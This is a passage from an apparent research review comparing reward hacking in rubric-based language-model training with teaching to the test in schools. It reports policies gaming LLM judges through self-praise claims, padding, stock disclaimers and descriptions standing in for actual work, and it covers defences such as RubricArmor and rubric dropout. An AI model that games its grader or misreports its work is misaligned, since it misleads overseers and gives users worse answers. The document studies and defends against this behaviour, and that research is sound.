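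Kentucky's early gap in reading was 15 times the average gap in *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which compared state and NAEP trends from 2009 to 2024. On average, scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations more on the state tests than on NAEP every two years. After correction for measurement error, the two trends correlated at between .74 and .83, so a rise on a state test usually goes with a smaller rise on NAEP. Teaching to the test is only one possible reason for the gap. The tests may also measure different skills, and some schools may influence which pupils take the state test.

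### Writing taught to the rubric

Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, accepts that standardised scoring of writing tests makes marks more reliable and schools easier to compare, but objects that it also standardises how teachers teach writing and how pupils write. The complaint is plausible, although Panadero and Jonsson found little direct evidence for most criticisms of rubrics.

For *The Testing Trap* (2002), George Hillocks interviewed teachers and administrators in five states and studied the states' writing tests. He found that teachers in states with short timed essays, such as Illinois and Texas, commonly taught the five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction with three reasons, a paragraph for each reason, and a conclusion. He preferred Kentucky's portfolios, for which pupils wrote several kinds of text over a longer period. Kentucky is also the state whose reading and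 maths scores had risen suspiciously, so one testing programme can affect different subjects differently.

Interviews can show what teachers teach, but not how well their pupils would have written otherwise. Coaching can also be hard to separate from teaching, as the five-paragraph essay shows. Organising an argument is a real skill, and a beginner may need a fixed plan. The plan becomes a problem if pupils give three reasons because the marker expects three, whether or not the third is any good. Brookhart warns against criteria based on counting, which make this problem worse.

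Medical checklists create a similar incentive if they give points for each question asked, as the one in Hodges and colleagues' study did. A candidate who knows that irrelevant questions lose no points has good reason to ask as many questions as time allows. The study doesn't show how many candidates do this.

### Essays that fooled a program

Automated essay scoring is the closest human precedent for a rubric reward, because the writer has to satisfy a program. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admission test for American graduate schools, developed a program called e-rater. An early version predicted the mark a human reader would give, using features such as the variety of sentence structures, the use of phrases that mark steps in an argument, and how closely the vocabulary resembled that of essays with high or low marks.

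Donald Powers and colleagues tested the essay-scoring program e-rater in *Stumping E-Rater* (2001). They told writing experts how e-rater worked and invited them to write essays that it would score too high or too low. Two trained readers marked the same essays for comparison. The writers succeeded more often at getting marks that were too high than marks that were too low. One of them got a high mark by writing some text and repeating it 37 times.

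The difference makes sense because a good essay usually needs the features that e-rater measured, such as varied sentences and words related to the topic, but a bad essay can easily have them too. Rubric criteria that check whether a response includes a required item have the same weakness, since a poor response can include it as easily as a good one.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students created BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense, with long sentences and rare words but no argument. A commercial scoring program gave one of its essays, about privacy, 5.4 out of 6. Length and a wide vocabulary are useful signs of quality when people are trying to write well, but they are much less useful when the author is only trying to produce those signs.

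ETS reasonably answered that e-rater doesn't decide GRE marks alone. A person also scores each essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ too much. Powers and colleagues had warned that marks could be inaccurate if an important test relied only on a program. Researchers at ETS later developed a way to detect BABEL's essays, but other tricks may require new detectors.

Neither experiment shows how often ordinary candidates fool a scoring program. Powers and colleagues' writers were experts with inside information, and candidates can't use BABEL in an examination room. Current language models would probably recognise BABEL's essays as nonsense. The more lasting problem is that e-rater's good agreement with human marks on ordinary essays didn't show how it would perform once writers started aiming at the features it measured. Testing a judge on ordinary responses has the same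 limitation.

### The case for teaching to the test

If a test samples a subject well, preparing for it may just mean teaching the subject. In a 2001 article, Popham objected to "item-teaching", where teachers drill pupils on the actual questions or close copies of them, but not to "curriculum-teaching", where they teach the knowledge and skills that the questions represent.

Suppose one criterion in a rubric requires claims with relevant evidence. A teacher can teach pupils to argue by showing them how to find evidence and decide whether it supports a claim. This may raise their marks and will help them with other essays. Telling them to write "for example" once in every paragraph may also raise their marks, but it won't teach them to argue.

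Item-teaching also takes time from other lessons. An article on the literacy website Reading Rockets quotes a complaint from Chicago that pupils spent two or more weeks learning to take a week-long test. By contrast, *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction* (Blazar and Pollard, 2017) describes the hope that demanding tests, with tasks like those pupils will meet outside school, could improve teaching. Kentucky's experience suggests that demanding tasks don't prevent score inflation by themselves.

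There is good evidence that pressure to raise scores can produce real learning. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, review studies of No Child Left Behind, a federal law that penalised schools with low scores. One study found that the law raised elementary maths scores on NAEP by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a gain that preparation for state tests can't easily explain. Effects in other subjects and grades ranged from positive to none. Ho and Polikoff conclude that holding schools accountable often improves achievement, but they quote a 2011 review in which the National Research Council judged the effects on low-stakes tests to be small and often close to zero.

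The same policy can produce both real learning and gaming. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* examined whether gains on that state's test were valid, and Koretz lists its results among those that resemble Kentucky's. But Ho and Polikoff describe a study that followed pupils from Texas high schools in the 1990s into adulthood. In schools at risk of a "low performing" label, scores rose, and pupils were more likely to finish college and earned more at 25. In higher-performing schools the effect was negative, which the researchers attributed to schools moving weak pupils into categories exempt from the test.

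Published criteria may also make marking fairer. Some pupils learn at home or from private tutors what an examiner wants, and others have to guess. Telling everyone reduces the tutored and home-coached pupils' advantage and should help weaker pupils most. Ho and Polikoff cite some indirect support for this from studies in which accountability had its strongest effects in the lowest-performing schools. Those studies were about pressure on schools, so they don't show that publishing a rubric has the same effect.

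Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, rejects the idea that high stakes inflate scores by leading teachers to teach to the test. He starts with a scandal from the 1980s, when the physician John Cannell found that every state using certain national tests reported an above-average result and blamed cheating by educators. Cheating inflates scores, but it's a poor explanation for Jennings and Bearak's results unless teachers mainly cheated on the most frequently tested standards.

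### Predictability, coverage and stakes

Predictability does little damage if the criteria cover the whole goal. Koretz quotes the economist Eric Hanushek's suggestion that examiners build a bank of questions covering all the relevant material and publish it in advance. Teaching to that test would be productive, because the easiest way to prepare for so many different questions would be to learn the subject. A short list of known questions has the opposite effect, even if each question is excellent. A rubric with five criteria is closer to the short list, but using it for many different assignments makes it harder for students to rely on stock answers.

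Students can learn to predict the form of a question as well as its content. In one study that Koretz cites, test-takers generally did better on close variants of a question than on questions with the same content in a less similar form. A rubric writer who always asks for an example, a limitation and a conclusion will similarly teach students to include all three in every answer.

Coverage matters because people neglect what the score leaves out, which can include other people. Under No Child Left Behind, a school's rating depended on the share of its pupils above a pass mark, which gave teachers a reason to concentrate on pupils just below it. Some studies found that teachers did this and that these pupils gained the most, but others didn't find this pattern in test results.

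Test scores can become inflated even when the stakes are informal. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied pupils in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but didn't face the sanctions that became common later. Four years after the district changed its testing programme, grade 3 maths scores were inflated by half a school year, according to Koretz's later summary. The study was a randomised experiment, so it is stronger evidence than most comparisons between state tests and NAEP.

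Higher stakes also make cheating more tempting. Ho and Polikoff cite a study of unusual score patterns in Chicago, which found that about 5% of teachers had probably cheated, and a scandal in Atlanta in which a court convicted 11 teachers of racketeering. A school that can't reach its target through better teaching has more reason to look for another way. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) therefore recommends targets that schools can attain.

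Most students and teachers have reasons to care about learning as well as the score, and have limited time to look for shortcuts. A policy trained on a rubric reward has neither restraint.

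## How language models exploit a rubric reward

A policy can raise its rubric reward without writing better responses. It may write things that the judge wrongly accepts, or it may meet the criteria while getting worse at whatever they leave out. A better judge helps with the first problem but can't add criteria missing from the rubric. The policy can fool the judge without intending to deceive, because training makes any response that earns more reward more likely.

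### One judge for training, three for checking

Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the judge's errors from the rubric's gaps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO four times, twice on 12,519 medical prompts and twice on 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. In each subject, the two runs differed only in the judge that gave the rewards, which was weak (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and strong (GPT-OSS-120B) in the other.

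Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. The training judge scored the answers, and so did the panel of three stronger models described earlier, which had no influence on training. Both the judge and the panel used the same criteria, weights and grading instructions, so any gap between their scores comes from the judges, not the rubric.

The main measure is the exploitation rate. It looks only at criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit 25 steps earlier:

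exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria. If all three panel models reject four of them and two of the three reject a fifth, the rate is 40%. The fifth doesn't count because the panel didn't reject it unanimously, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues call the rate a lower bound.

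| Subject | Weak judge, first checkpoint | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The exploitation rate showed no upward trend with the strong judge. The weak training judge's score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. When the researchers repeated the medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel's scores were higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

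The 65% is the rate of false credit among newly credited criteria, not among all credited criteria. Because the policy's responses vary from one sample to the next, the newly credited criteria include some that it met at one checkpoint, missed at the next and then met again. Once real progress stops, fewer of the newly credited criteria are real gains, so the rate can rise even if false credit is no more common overall. The panel's flat score is therefore more direct evidence that the policy had stopped improving.

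HealthBench scores, graded by a different judge (GPT-4.1), support this. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper says this policy lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores imply about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge therefore still improved the policy, and most of the gain remained after the later exploitation.

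It's less clear how much the policy exploited the strong judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the panel's unanimous verdict had 80.5 and 80.3. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be disagreement between about equally good graders. The comparison can't settle this because it used responses from older GPT-4 models rather than from a policy trained against one of the judges.

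*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar result for policies trained with GRPO on medical and science rubrics. The policies learned to satisfy their training judge, but their responses didn't get better as measured by a stronger judge and by benchmarks unlike the training data. The two papers share an author, Yunzhong He, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

### What the judges wrongly accepted

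Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. They had GPT-5.4 explain each mistake and grouped the explanations into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Judge's mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | What the response says |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Advises taking off rings and leaving clothing that has stuck to the burn | "Take off any rings." |
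| Credits unstated content | 34.6% | Says to see a doctor if the burn is bigger than your hand | "Keep an eye on the burn for a few days." |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | Says that ice can damage burned skin | "Temperature matters when you treat a burn." |

The judges' most common mistake, in 32.9% of cases, was to give credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement. They did this even though they were instructed to refuse credit unless the response met every part of a criterion. This supports the advice to write atomic criteria. In another 21.1% of cases, the judges checked only that the response was on the right topic.

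The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect basic limits of grading with rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but some of the similarity could come from how GPT-5.4 describes mistakes. It was on the panel and wrote all the descriptions, under instructions written on the assumption that the training judge was wrong.

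### Higher scores for worse answers

To look for gaps in the rubric, the researchers compared the original model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

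| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

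The mix of criteria in the rubrics may explain this. An AI classifier sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The last two rows of the next table are absence-based.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
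| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The policy improved most on criteria that take little knowledge to meet. Disclaimers carried 8.4% of the weight but supplied about a fifth of the total improvement, measured as weight times gain.

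Such a rubric can reward padding. Suppose it gives nine points for content and one for containing no false statements. Adding a paragraph that earns a content point but includes a false statement leaves the score unchanged. Adding a second paragraph like it raises the score by one, because the response has already lost the accuracy point. *RubricArmor* likewise treats defects in the rubric as a cause of reward hacking and tries to repair them before training starts.

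### How much worse were the answers?

Even the judges without the rubric had, in effect, a generic one. Their instructions listed the five qualities in the ratings table and included a rule that a response listing many items with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. That rule penalized almost exactly what the trained model did, so a judge told only to pick the better response might have preferred the original less often. But the two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also preferred an untrained model's medical answers, so the result probably doesn't depend entirely on these instructions.

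The fall in factual correctness may also be partly an effect of length. The judges scored correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. A response almost three times as long will usually contain more errors even if the same share of its statements is true. For the same prompt, checkpoints whose responses met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). The policy seems to have become wordier without becoming less accurate per claim. This is a milder fault, but a patient could still act on one of the extra false statements.

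Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't establish that the balance of the rubric caused the decline. Testing that would require training the same policy with more weight on absence-based criteria. A rubric reward also doesn't always lengthen responses. In *Autorubric*'s training run, responses became a third shorter.

The judge also affected how much the answers declined. The table shows the change in GPT-5.4's overall rating, given without the rubric.

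| Subject | Trained with weak judge | Trained with strong judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

Mahmoud and colleagues say the strong judge roughly halved the decline in both subjects, but it removed about four fifths of the decline in science. They trained each version only once, so the remaining 0.31-point decline in science could be partly chance. The evidence of a decline is firmer in medicine, because all three judges separately rated the original model higher.

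On HealthBench prompts, the same medical policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, of which 76.1% by weight are presence-based. This balance can explain why judges with and without the rubric agreed more often. But the policy hadn't trained on those criteria and the judges giving the ratings didn't see them, so the criteria can't explain the smaller fall in ratings. A more likely reason is that responses to these prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

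The human experts checked only verdicts on single criteria and did not compare whole responses. The claim that the trained model's answers are worse is therefore based only on comparisons by three language models, which may all be biased toward shorter answers.

### Responses that praise themselves

Some exploitation is easy to recognise. *AdvancedIF* reports that, in early experiments, the policy added statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. These statements are useless to the user but can persuade a judge that is checking whether the response followed the instructions.

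In one example, the prompt asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks. A policy trained with an ordinary Llama 4 Maverick judge wrote an invitation, counted its exclamation marks underneath, and then produced three more complete copies, introducing each as a rewrite. A second policy, trained with a judge that had learned from experts' verdicts, wrote an invitation with ten exclamation marks. This also broke the rule, but unlike the first policy's output, a parent could have sent it.

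Given another prompt, a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class, the policy added a note after each joke to explain that it mentioned a number and met the requirements. He et al. concluded from reading examples that the judge trained on experts' verdicts was harder to exploit, but they don't report how often either policy exploited its judge.

The early overviews in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* are a similar case. The paper doesn't explain why they scored well, but the most likely reason seems to be that, as in the other paper, the judge accepted a description of a good response as evidence of one. To take an invented example, a policy asked for a three-stanza poem about autumn might reply that the poem has three stanzas, describes falling leaves and ends hopefully. A judge going through the checklist would find every item mentioned, even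 though the policy wrote no poem.

The overviews also show that exploitation can happen without GRPO. That paper used DPO, which makes overviews more likely if the judge ranks them above real but imperfect answers.

### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited or when it started doing so. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time, using a set-up they call CHERRL. One judge scores the response against the rubric from 0 to 1, and a second adds 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the bonus rises without any improvement in the rubric score.

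Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight runs, each with one planted bias. Four runs used general instruction following and four used medical questions. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Task | Exploitation starts at step | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polite or reassuring closing | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Set phrases such as "feel free" | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
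| Certain words, such as "empower" | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Polite or reassuring closing | Instructions | Not exploited | – |
| Fixed layout | Medical | Not exploited | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. In both tasks, the policy exploited biases with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature found in good responses becomes more common as those responses do, whereas the rubric score discourages a feature found mostly in poor ones. With only three exploited biases per task, both orderings would occur by chance one time in 36, so the evidence is suggestive but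 more cases are needed.

The two unexploited features were probably too rare for training to reinforce. If one response in a thousand has the feature, and GRPO compares responses in groups of eight, fewer than 1% of groups contain it. In the other groups, the bonus has no effect on training.

Features that are harder to produce seem to spread more slowly after the policy discovers them. When asked directly, the untrained policy produced the three-part layout in 66% of attempts and the other features in 95% to 100%. The layout was the only exploited feature that spread slowly. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 made the policy start exploiting the "feel free" phrases at step 70 instead of step 133, but didn't make the layout spread faster.

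The harm from a planted bias depended on which habit it rewarded. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for closing phrases raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

A general test can miss this damage. On the instruction task, the bonus for self-praise lowered the score on IFBench, which checks instruction following, from 31.7 to 23.7. But the Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same habits.

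These runs are more useful for comparing biases than for predicting when exploitation will start in practice. A bonus worth half the maximum rubric score is probably much larger than most natural biases, and the researchers tested only one small policy. The rubric score used as a proxy for true quality also comes from a language model, although two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps themselves, and their scores differed from the model's by only 0.095 on average.

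### How far the comparison with students holds

The medical policy did something close to what Koretz calls reallocation, shifting its responses towards the rubric content that carried most of the weight. Conciseness earned little reward and suffered, like the algebra standard that New York never tested. The disclaimers and stock closings are more like coaching. Like the five-paragraph essay, they are useful only in the right place.

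The weak judge also failed in the same way as e-rater. It agreed with the panel on most verdicts about the untrained model's responses, but their scores diverged once training rewarded whatever the judge accepted. The dragon invitation and its copies loosely resemble the essay that repeated the same text 37 times. Self-praise has no obvious classroom parallel, since a pupil is unlikely to impress a teacher by saying at the end of an essay that it meets every requirement.

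The biggest difference between students and the policy is that students can read the rubric, whereas the policy sees only the prompt and learns by trial and error what earns a reward. When Mahmoud and colleagues added the rubric to the medical prompts, the panel's score for the untrained model rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38.

A policy can learn only what tends to earn reward across thousands of questions, whereas a student with the rubric can aim for the marks on a particular question. This would explain why the exploited habits are so general. It also means that keeping the rubric secret doesn't protect a reward, though it does make a test harder to coach for. Writing a new rubric for every prompt stops the policy from memorising answers, but the rubrics still share features, such as a preference for more content.

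Trial and error is slow, but the policy gets far more attempts than any student. In one medical run, the judge marks about a million responses, from 12,519 prompts with 16 responses each and five passes through the data. But the policy can exploit only the weaknesses its own responses happen to reveal. In CHERRL, it never found two of the eight planted biases. The expert writers who tested e-rater, by contrast, could use its weaknesses as soon as someone explained them.

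Training changes how the policy responds to everyone, whereas a pupil who writes a formulaic essay for an examiner can still write a natural letter to a friend. On the HealthBench conversations, which weren't part of its training, the medical policy's answers were also longer, less concise and less accurate.

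## Detecting and reducing exploitation

A rubric is easiest to repair before training begins. Some weaknesses will remain, so during training the developer also needs a second way to evaluate the policy's answers and a rule for when to stop.

### Penalties and universal requirements

Most of the reward in the medical experiment came from including content, so an obvious fix is to deduct points for errors and padding. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding such criteria but didn't test them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing the pitfall criteria didn't change the trained model's score, so penalties may help only if they target mistakes the policy makes.

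The penalty for false statements also has to be large enough to discourage padding. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of earning a one-point criterion and a 20% chance of containing a false statement. On average it gains 0.3 points and loses 0.2 times the penalty, so padding lowers the average score only if the penalty is more than 1.5 points. The judge should apply the penalty to each false statement, not only the first. The penalty only works if the judge knows enough to spot the errors.

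Padding is easier to penalise because a program can count words. Goel and colleagues deducted a full point from research plans longer than 750 words. A fixed limit like this works better for one kind of task than for a mixture of quick and difficult questions.

Some requirements apply to every prompt, such as the item about relevance and tone that RLCF adds to each checklist. He et al., whose policy praised its own answers, add a fixed set of criteria against known tricks. Once written, these requirements add little work, but they cover only tricks the researchers have already seen.

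### Attacking the rubric first

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for new ways to exploit the rubric before training starts. An attacker model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task. If the judge gives it full marks, another model decides, without seeing the rubric, whether the answer has a real and serious fault. If so, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the changes.

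In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also says Paris is in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check for that error. The method resembles the e-rater experiment, in which experts wrote essays to fool the scoring program, but it also repairs each weakness it finds.

The researchers compared rubrics by how often each gave the better of two responses the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), one of the rival methods, refines a rubric by comparing excellent responses with merely good ones. Its rationale is that mistakes in the reward matter most among the highest-scoring responses.

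| Rubric | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Written from the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model describes possible faults | 71.7% |
| Revised after a model writes an ordinary answer that passes | 72.8% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise the rubric achieved less than a quarter of RubricArmor's gain, so it seems important to write out a bad answer and confirm that it passes the rubric. The rubrics hardly grew, with their average length on one group of tests rising from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

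Yang and colleagues also trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 WildChat queries. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. (They changed the scoring of HealthBench-Hard, so its scores aren't comparable with HealthBench scores elsewhere.)

| Policy and test | Before training | Rubric from prompt alone | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
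| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench-Hard | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 35.3 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 37.9 |

This is decent evidence that the repaired rubrics are better, although the figures for *Chasing the Tail* come from a competitor's tests. It is weak evidence that they prevent exploitation, because training lasted only about 47 updates (three passes through 2,000 queries, at 128 per update). In the longer medical runs with a weak judge, the reference scores did not peak until step 200 or later.

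Each successful round takes at least six model calls, but the developer runs the process only once per prompt. For more than half of the queries, the process stopped early, after three rounds in a row without an accepted repair. The same language model served as the attacker, the quality judge and the repair model, so a fault that it can't detect would remain after every round.

### Hiding some of the criteria

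*Rubric Dropout* makes the reward less predictable during training. At each step, the method drops a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward calculation, but always keeps at least three. The same criteria count for all 16 responses to a prompt, so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the number of judge calls doesn't change.

Randomly leaving out criteria may help because it makes the reward for exploiting any single criterion noisier. Suppose one response leads its group by a full point on one criterion, and another leads by a tenth of a point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average half a point. But the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first lead and only 0.16 for the second, so broad improvement gets a steadier reward. The researchers offer this as an intuition,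 not an established mechanism.

The experiments used Qwen3 models of three sizes, trained for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each model's answers on HealthBench-Hard (medicine) or ResearchQA (science). The late scores in the table are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
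| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In every row, the best score without dropout is higher than either late score with it, so stopping training at the peak would have helped more. Choosing the best of about 30 measurements slightly inflates the peak score, but this can't explain a gap of ten points or more in science. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't measure the peak accurately.

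Most of these figures come from single runs. The researchers repeated only the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, and the second run scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The three-point gain in that row may therefore be due to chance, and so may the smaller gains in medicine. The gains in science are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

On the 8B medical task, scores late in training were at or above the baseline for dropout rates from 20% to 50% and slightly below it at 60%. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ, scored 27.0, 1.2 points below ordinary training. That result also came from a single run and used a simplified version of POW3R.

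Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout, the practice of hiding some criteria at random. Four of the 16 criteria in one medical rubric concern why older children rarely get a certain elbow injury. Hiding eight criteria at random removes all four only about 4% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides or keeps each group together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the later pair of 4B medical runs, and in the earlier pair ordinary dropout won by 1.1 points.

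Dropout hides half of the rubric's criteria at each step, but it only partly resembles an unpredictable exam. The critics of predictable tests whom Koretz describes want questions that pupils haven't practised, whereas the policy is eventually rewarded on every criterion in the rubric. Dropout therefore makes each step less predictable without widening what the rubric covers.

### Adding criteria as the policy changes

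Adding new criteria can widen a rubric's coverage. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares the current policy's responses with those of a reference model and turns the differences into new criteria. *DR Tulu* also revises its rubrics during training and uses negative criteria to discourage unwanted behaviour. If a policy starts adding self-praise to the end of every answer, a comparison with older answers should reveal the change, and a new criterion can penalise it.

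Methods that revise the rubric during training react only to what the policy has already done, as Yang and colleagues point out. They also need extra model calls throughout training, and a careless new criterion can create a new weakness. Scores from before and after a change of criteria aren't comparable, so developers who use these methods should keep recording the score on the original rubric.

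### Getting a second opinion

The most direct check is to have a stronger judge grade a sample of the policy's answers on the same rubric. The stronger judge should come from a different model family, because related models may share mistakes. A constant difference between the judges' scores doesn't matter much, since one judge may be harsher. The warning sign is that the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score levels off or falls.

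Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 to 25 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so developers rarely use such an expensive judge for every reward. Using it to check a sample is much cheaper. The training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run graded about a million responses. If the expensive judge also graded 300 responses every 25 steps, it would grade about 5,700 in total, which at those prices would add 11% to 14% to the cost of grading.

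The same sample can reveal gaps in the rubric if a judge also compares the policy's and the original model's answers without seeing the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's choices with and without the rubric matched on only 28% of the prompts where both comparisons gave a clear winner. On HealthBench prompts they matched on 59%. The judges saw each pair in both orders, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first.

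This check resembles a second, holistic reading of an essay, or the global rating that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend alongside a checklist. A separate judge should do the check to limit the halo effect.

Answer length is easy to track. Answers grew to 4.1 times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science with the weak judge, and to 2.8 and 1.6 times with the strong judge. In the science run without dropout in *Rubric Dropout*, every answer late in training hit the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Longer answers can also be better, so when length grows rapidly, it is worth reading some answers before deciding whether to stop training.

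A developer can track false claims by having a model list and check the factual claims in each answer. The developer should use the same prompts at every checkpoint, because hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, and mixing prompts together can hide a rise in errors as the score on each prompt improves. Recording errors per claim as well as per answer helps show whether errors increased because answers make more claims or because a larger share of the claims are false.

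### Audit items

In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (2010), Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed putting audit items into tests to detect inflated scores. An audit item covers the same material as the usual questions, but in a form that coaching doesn't prepare pupils for. If the usual question on percentages asks for 15% of $80, an audit item might give the old and new prices and ask for the percentage discount. Scores are probably inflated if pupils improve much more on the usual questions than on the audit items.

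To check whether gains extend beyond the rewarded criteria, a developer could randomly choose some criteria to leave out of the reward for the whole run. Suppose the policy first meets 40% of both the rewarded and the withheld criteria, and later meets 70% of the rewarded ones and 50% of the withheld ones. Only 10 of the 30 percentage points gained on the rewarded criteria have carried over to the withheld ones. Each group of similar criteria should be either all rewarded or all withheld, because a withheld near-duplicate of a rewarded criterion would improve along with it. Criterion dropout can't provide this check because it rewards every criterion at some point.

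Criteria withheld from the reward can show that a policy has learned only what the reward covers, but reading the answers without the rubric is a better test for padding, because the withheld criteria reflect the same writer's habits as those used in the reward. If nearly all the criteria are met by adding content, a policy that pads its answers may improve on both sets.

### The self-internalization gap

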